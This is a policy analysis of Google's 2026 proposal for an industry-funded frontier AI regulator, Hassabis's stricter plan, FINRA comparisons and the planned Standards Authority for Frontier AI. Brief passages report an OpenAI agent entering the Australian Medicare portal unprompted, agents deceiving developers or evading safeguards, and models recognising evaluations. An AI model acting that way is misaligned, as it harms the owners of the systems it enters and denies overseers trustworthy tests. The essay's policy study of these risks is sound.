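Google wants Congress to add some new rules, mostly for chatbots that children use. Companies would have to take reasonable steps to filter out sexual and romantic content, remind children that the chatbot is not a person, and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. They could not use unpredictable rewards to keep children coming back. If a user brought up suicide or self-harm, the chatbot would have to pause and show where to get help. Google also wants a federal requirement for hidden, tamper-resistant marks in AI-generated images, video and audio.

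On copyright, Google defends its own business. It says training on public web pages should remain legal without payment, and copyright law should apply only to outputs that copy someone's work. The paper's remaining proposals concern job training, privacy technology and the power grid.

The rules for children would address some of the harms alleged in the states' lawsuits against OpenAI, but they would do little about chatbots' mistakes. Unless the teenager in the Iowa case had mentioned harming himself, a rule about self-harm would probably not have prevented ChatGPT's alleged advice about drugs. Google proposes no standard of accuracy for medical, legal or financial advice from a general-purpose chatbot, and no agency to set one.

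The two halves of the paper also overlap, because the most popular chatbots run on frontier models. ChatGPT would presumably come under both the FARO, for its ability to help someone make a weapon, and consumer law, for what it tells teenagers.

### What changed after 2023

Google's 2026 proposal almost eliminates the hub. Google gives NIST one possible task, writing the test that determines which models count as frontier, and does not ask it to advise the FDA or the banking regulators. The proposal does not rule out that advisory role, and relying on existing law still means relying on the agencies that enforce it. But Google no longer presents the exchange between a technical center and the sector regulators as the core of its plan.

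Google says it wants a FARO because frontier models have become much better at hacking and biology and pose different risks from everyday applications. It also thinks the technology moves too fast for "traditional bureaucracy". A private body could pay market salaries and employ people with security clearances. Pay is a serious problem for a government tester such as CAISI. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so CAISI's whole budget would pay for ten to fifteen of them, with nothing left for computers.

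The paper does not explain why Google changed its mind about upstream rules, and it does not mention the hub-and-spoke model. The most likely explanation, which Google hints at, is that AI models have changed. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview two months earlier. A FARO also lets Google support binding rules for developers without supporting the "Department of AI" it opposed in 2023.

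### One model's way through the FARO

The table shows how the steps Google describes would apply to a hypothetical company that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the provisional threshold.

| Step | What happens | Who could stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The company joins the FARO because its model exceeds 10^26 operations | The company |
| Safety framework | The company publishes its risk levels and the precautions for each, its security for unreleased weights, its plan for serious incidents and its internal oversight | The company |
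| Early access | The company lets the government examine the model if it advances the state of the art in a sensitive field such as hacking | The company; the government's program is voluntary |
| Attestation | The company declares to the FARO that it has followed its framework and applied suitable standards for testing and reducing risk | The company; perhaps the FARO |
| Yearly audit of procedure | An independent auditor checks whether the company followed its framework | Nobody, if the model is already on sale |
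| Corrections | The company responds to the findings and plans its fixes before the report becomes final | Nobody, if the model is already on sale |
| Confidential report | The auditor sends the final report to the FARO | Nobody, if the model is already on sale; the FARO might demand changes |
| Audit of substance, in later years | Independent auditors test the model itself against the FARO's standards | The FARO, if passing becomes a condition of release |

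The attestation is the first point at which an outsider might stop the model, but Google leaves it unclear whether the FARO could do so. Google says that a FARO could "verify" safety practices before launch, and compares it to bodies that enforce binding rules on their members. It does not say whether the FARO could reject an attestation, how long it would have to decide, or what would happen to a company that released its model anyway. Thomas, who supports a body of this kind, calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals.

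The yearly audit might come too late to matter for this model. If the company releases it in March and the auditor arrives in December, customers will have used it for nine months, and the company may already have replaced it. The auditor would also review a standard set of documents and check whether the company had kept its own promises, so the company would benefit from a lax framework, as it does under California's law.

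Google's proposal would let a company correct its faults before the auditor's report is final, which makes sense as a way to get them fixed. But Google does not say whether the final report would record that people had been using an untested model if, for example, the company ran a test of whether the model can help make biological weapons only after the auditor found that it had skipped it.

Keeping the reports confidential makes sense, because a description of how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers. Under Google's plan, though, only the FARO is sure to receive them. A hospital choosing between two models would learn nothing from the audits, and neither would the FDA. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders already lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. The Council on Foreign Relations paper suggests publishing ratings, giving detailed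 findings to the developer and sharing classified details only with the government.

A capability test would eventually replace the 10^26 threshold. The company could then leave the FARO if its model proved poor at hacking and weapons design, while a developer with a smaller but more dangerous model would have to join. Google would let either NIST or the FARO write the test. Thomas would leave the decision to the supervising agency, because existing members have an interest in where the threshold is set.

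### Weapons and hacking, but not loss of control

Google's capability test covers only hacking and weapons, whereas California's law also covers loss of control. Google's paper does not use the terms "misalignment" or "loss of control", and it uses "deceptive" only about misleading media.

The proposal could still cover misalignment indirectly. Google cites Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which addresses misalignment, as an example for the FARO to build on. The FARO could also adopt further safety rules from industry practice. In addition, a misaligned model would need considerable skill to do great damage, and a model able to break into a power company's network would count as frontier even if it never tried to.

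But a FARO that tested only whether a model can help a hacker could rate that skill correctly without finding out whether the model would hack someone unasked. The OpenAI agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal did so without a malicious user.

Another weakness is that the attestation comes just before a release, so it would not cover earlier use inside the developer's laboratory. The safety framework would apply earlier, but Google asks that it cover the protection of unreleased weights from theft and tampering, not limits on what the model may do inside the company. A FARO could go further, and Thomas wants models that developers use only internally to pass safety tests too.

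### Hassabis's stricter version

On 14 July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Like Google's proposal, it calls for an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Hassabis's body would test models from the beginning, whereas Google's FARO would start with procedures and leave substantive tests for later.

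At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. In practice this would be close to licensing, although a private body would grant approval.

Hassabis does not set a date for the compulsory stage or say who would decide that the tests were ready. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary participation but wanted a precise plan for making it compulsory. Without such a plan, a developer that disliked its results could keep arguing that the tests needed more work.

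The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other serious dangers. They could also check AI agents for deception and attempts to get around safeguards, neither of which Google's paper includes. The body would update its tests about every three months at first, and would eventually write secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

Secret questions would not solve the whole problem, because a model may still recognize that someone is testing it. To repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiments on a new model, the standards body would need the same access that OpenAI gave them to o3, and probably more than 30 days.

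Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. This would affect unfinished models, which nothing in Google's paper does. He does not say who would call for the slowdown or whether a developer could refuse. Competitors who agree to slow down might break antitrust law, so they would probably need an exemption.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both called it thoughtful. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has instead called for a government agency like the FAA that could block unsafe models.

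### How financial self-regulation works

Both Google and Hassabis point to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google also cites the American Medical Association as a precedent, but it is a poor one because state boards license doctors and many doctors never join the association. FINRA has much more power than the association, and Thomas (2026) explains how it works in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, an article that Google's paper links to.

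Every brokerage firm that deals with the public has to join FINRA. It has more than 3,000 member firms, and their fees give it a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. It writes rules on matters such as customer protection, record-keeping and fraud. A major rule change needs the SEC's approval after public comment, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it.

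FINRA also inspects its members. If it finds that a broker put a retired couple's savings into risky shares to earn commissions, it can fine the firm, make it repay the couple and ban the broker from the industry. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules and take firms to court itself.

Much of this would suit AI. A FARO could replace an outdated hacking test within days, whereas Congress might need years. Thomas notes that Anthropic gave up its unilateral safety commitments because its competitors were "blazing ahead". Compulsory membership would ease that pressure, because a careful developer would lose less by running tests if its competitors had to run them too.

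### Where the comparison fails

The most obvious difference is the number of members. If FINRA's 3,000 firms paid equal fees, losing one would cut its income by about 0.03%, while a FARO with five members paying equal fees would lose 20%. Thomas acknowledges that a small membership concentrates power, but thinks it would also make the members easier to watch. A frontier developer could not hide among thousands of firms as Bernie Madoff did when he committed fraud.

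FINRA can also do much of its work after misconduct occurs, without approving each sale of shares in advance, because a dishonest broker can usually repay the money. A FARO would have to prevent irreversible harms, using tests far less reliable than an inspection of a firm's accounts.

FINRA's main enforcement tool, exclusion from the market, cannot work as well against open-weight models. Thomas would let American cloud companies and businesses use only open-weight models that had passed the required tests. That might keep an unsafe model out of a bank, but he accepts that it would not stop a determined individual from using one.

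Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. Kahn also describes how FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but did not use it in the first year, even though a consulting company found at least 13 firms that deserved the label.

The Constitution may be a bigger obstacle than any of these problems. Congress cannot give a private body power over other companies unless the government keeps control of how the body uses it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes how FINRA tried to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast procedure. A federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes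 further than the court and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional.

A FARO that tried to block a dangerous model might face the same obstacle. If a government agency had to approve the decision first, the FARO would lose some of the speed that is its main advantage over an agency. Congress could reduce the delay by passing a law that sets a short deadline for the review.

Cato's own solution closely resembles Google's 2023 hub-and-spoke design, with private experts added. Several private testing bodies would each answer to an agency that knows the subject. One for biological risks might report to the health department, and another for hacking to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CAISI would keep the agencies informed and set a minimum standard for all of them. The proposal has the same difficulty with misalignment as Google's design, because a model that deceives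 its developer does not belong to any of these subjects. CAISI would have to deal with it, but CAISI lacks legal power, and the Cato Institute wants coercive decisions to stay with agencies that have it.

### Who would control the overseer

The Council on Foreign Relations paper compares a FARO's funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from banks for rating their investments and gave top grades to many investments that failed in 2008. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts through its board, which has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. If two public members came to share the industry's views, those views would have a majority on the board. Google proposes a mix of independent and industry directors but doesn't say which group would be larger. Hassabis told Axios he wants an independent majority.

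Thomas replies that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that a FARO would bring some of this into a public process. He would give independent directors a majority of two or three seats and require each new independent director to win support from both sides of the board. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the FARO, and those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would make the FARO less dependent on any single developer, though not independent of Google, which develops frontier models and also sells computing power.

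He also expects members to want strict enforcement against their rivals. That may be true when a rule hurts one company more than another, but five companies that meet regularly could also find it convenient to go easy on each other. The FARO would need a supervisor willing to step in if they did.

The Council on Foreign Relations paper would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the people who define what "safe" means, so the standards would need another source of funding. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. The *Washington Examiner*'s "Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd" defends industry funding, arguing that testers could rely on it without waiting for Congress each year, while the government would keep the final say on binding rules.

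An independent body also needs access to the models. The Council's paper would tie developers' funding to access for several years, including to models they use only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Google's plan includes no such guarantee for the FARO. Any body with this access would also become a target for foreign spies, since it would know the weaknesses of every leading model before release.

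The criticism partly supports Google on measurement. The Council on Foreign Relations paper recommends certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring before certifying individual models, because tests of frontier models are still immature. Google similarly proposes auditing procedure first and substance later. But a yearly review of documents is much less than continuous monitoring, and a company can follow its procedures perfectly while its tests miss the danger.

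Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that the industry should be in charge at all. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he stresses the need to make AI laboratories' decisions serve the public interest. In an earlier Brookings article, *With AI we need both competition and safety*, he called for enforceable safety standards for every company and warned that without them some would cut corners and leave others to bear the consequences.

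Thomas agrees with that diagnosis and would answer that a FARO with compulsory membership, binding rules and a government supervisor is more than self-regulation. This is convincing only if Congress legislates all three. Without a law, developers could refuse to join, or leave once the rules became expensive.

### From the White House to a private authority

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the government seemed likely to provide at least a supervisor for such a body. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The SEC knows how to supervise a body like FINRA but has no particular expertise in biological weapons or hacking.

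The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the order did not win enough support inside the administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, also mentions opposition from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and says the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

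OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was already working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

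The authority would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify outside auditors. The planners had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or how it would divide testing with CAISI. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though the standards might later apply to them. Some people in the industry feared the authority would make it harder for these competitors to influence the rules.

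This plan keeps the industry funding and expertise of Google's FARO but drops the federal supervisor, which Google had presented as the protection against self-interest. It also isn't established by law. Thomas thinks the president could use the Defense Production Act to shield a voluntary agreement among developers from antitrust claims, and could make government contracts depend on following its standards. These measures would give companies a reason to join, but a later president could reverse them.

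The companies do not appear to have launched the authority by early December 2026. They promised the White House that they would hire auditors by 31 December, so they may have to do so before there is an authority to certify those auditors. Stan found no account of the authority's enforcement powers, so it is unclear what it could do if Google, OpenAI or Anthropic released a model that failed its tests.
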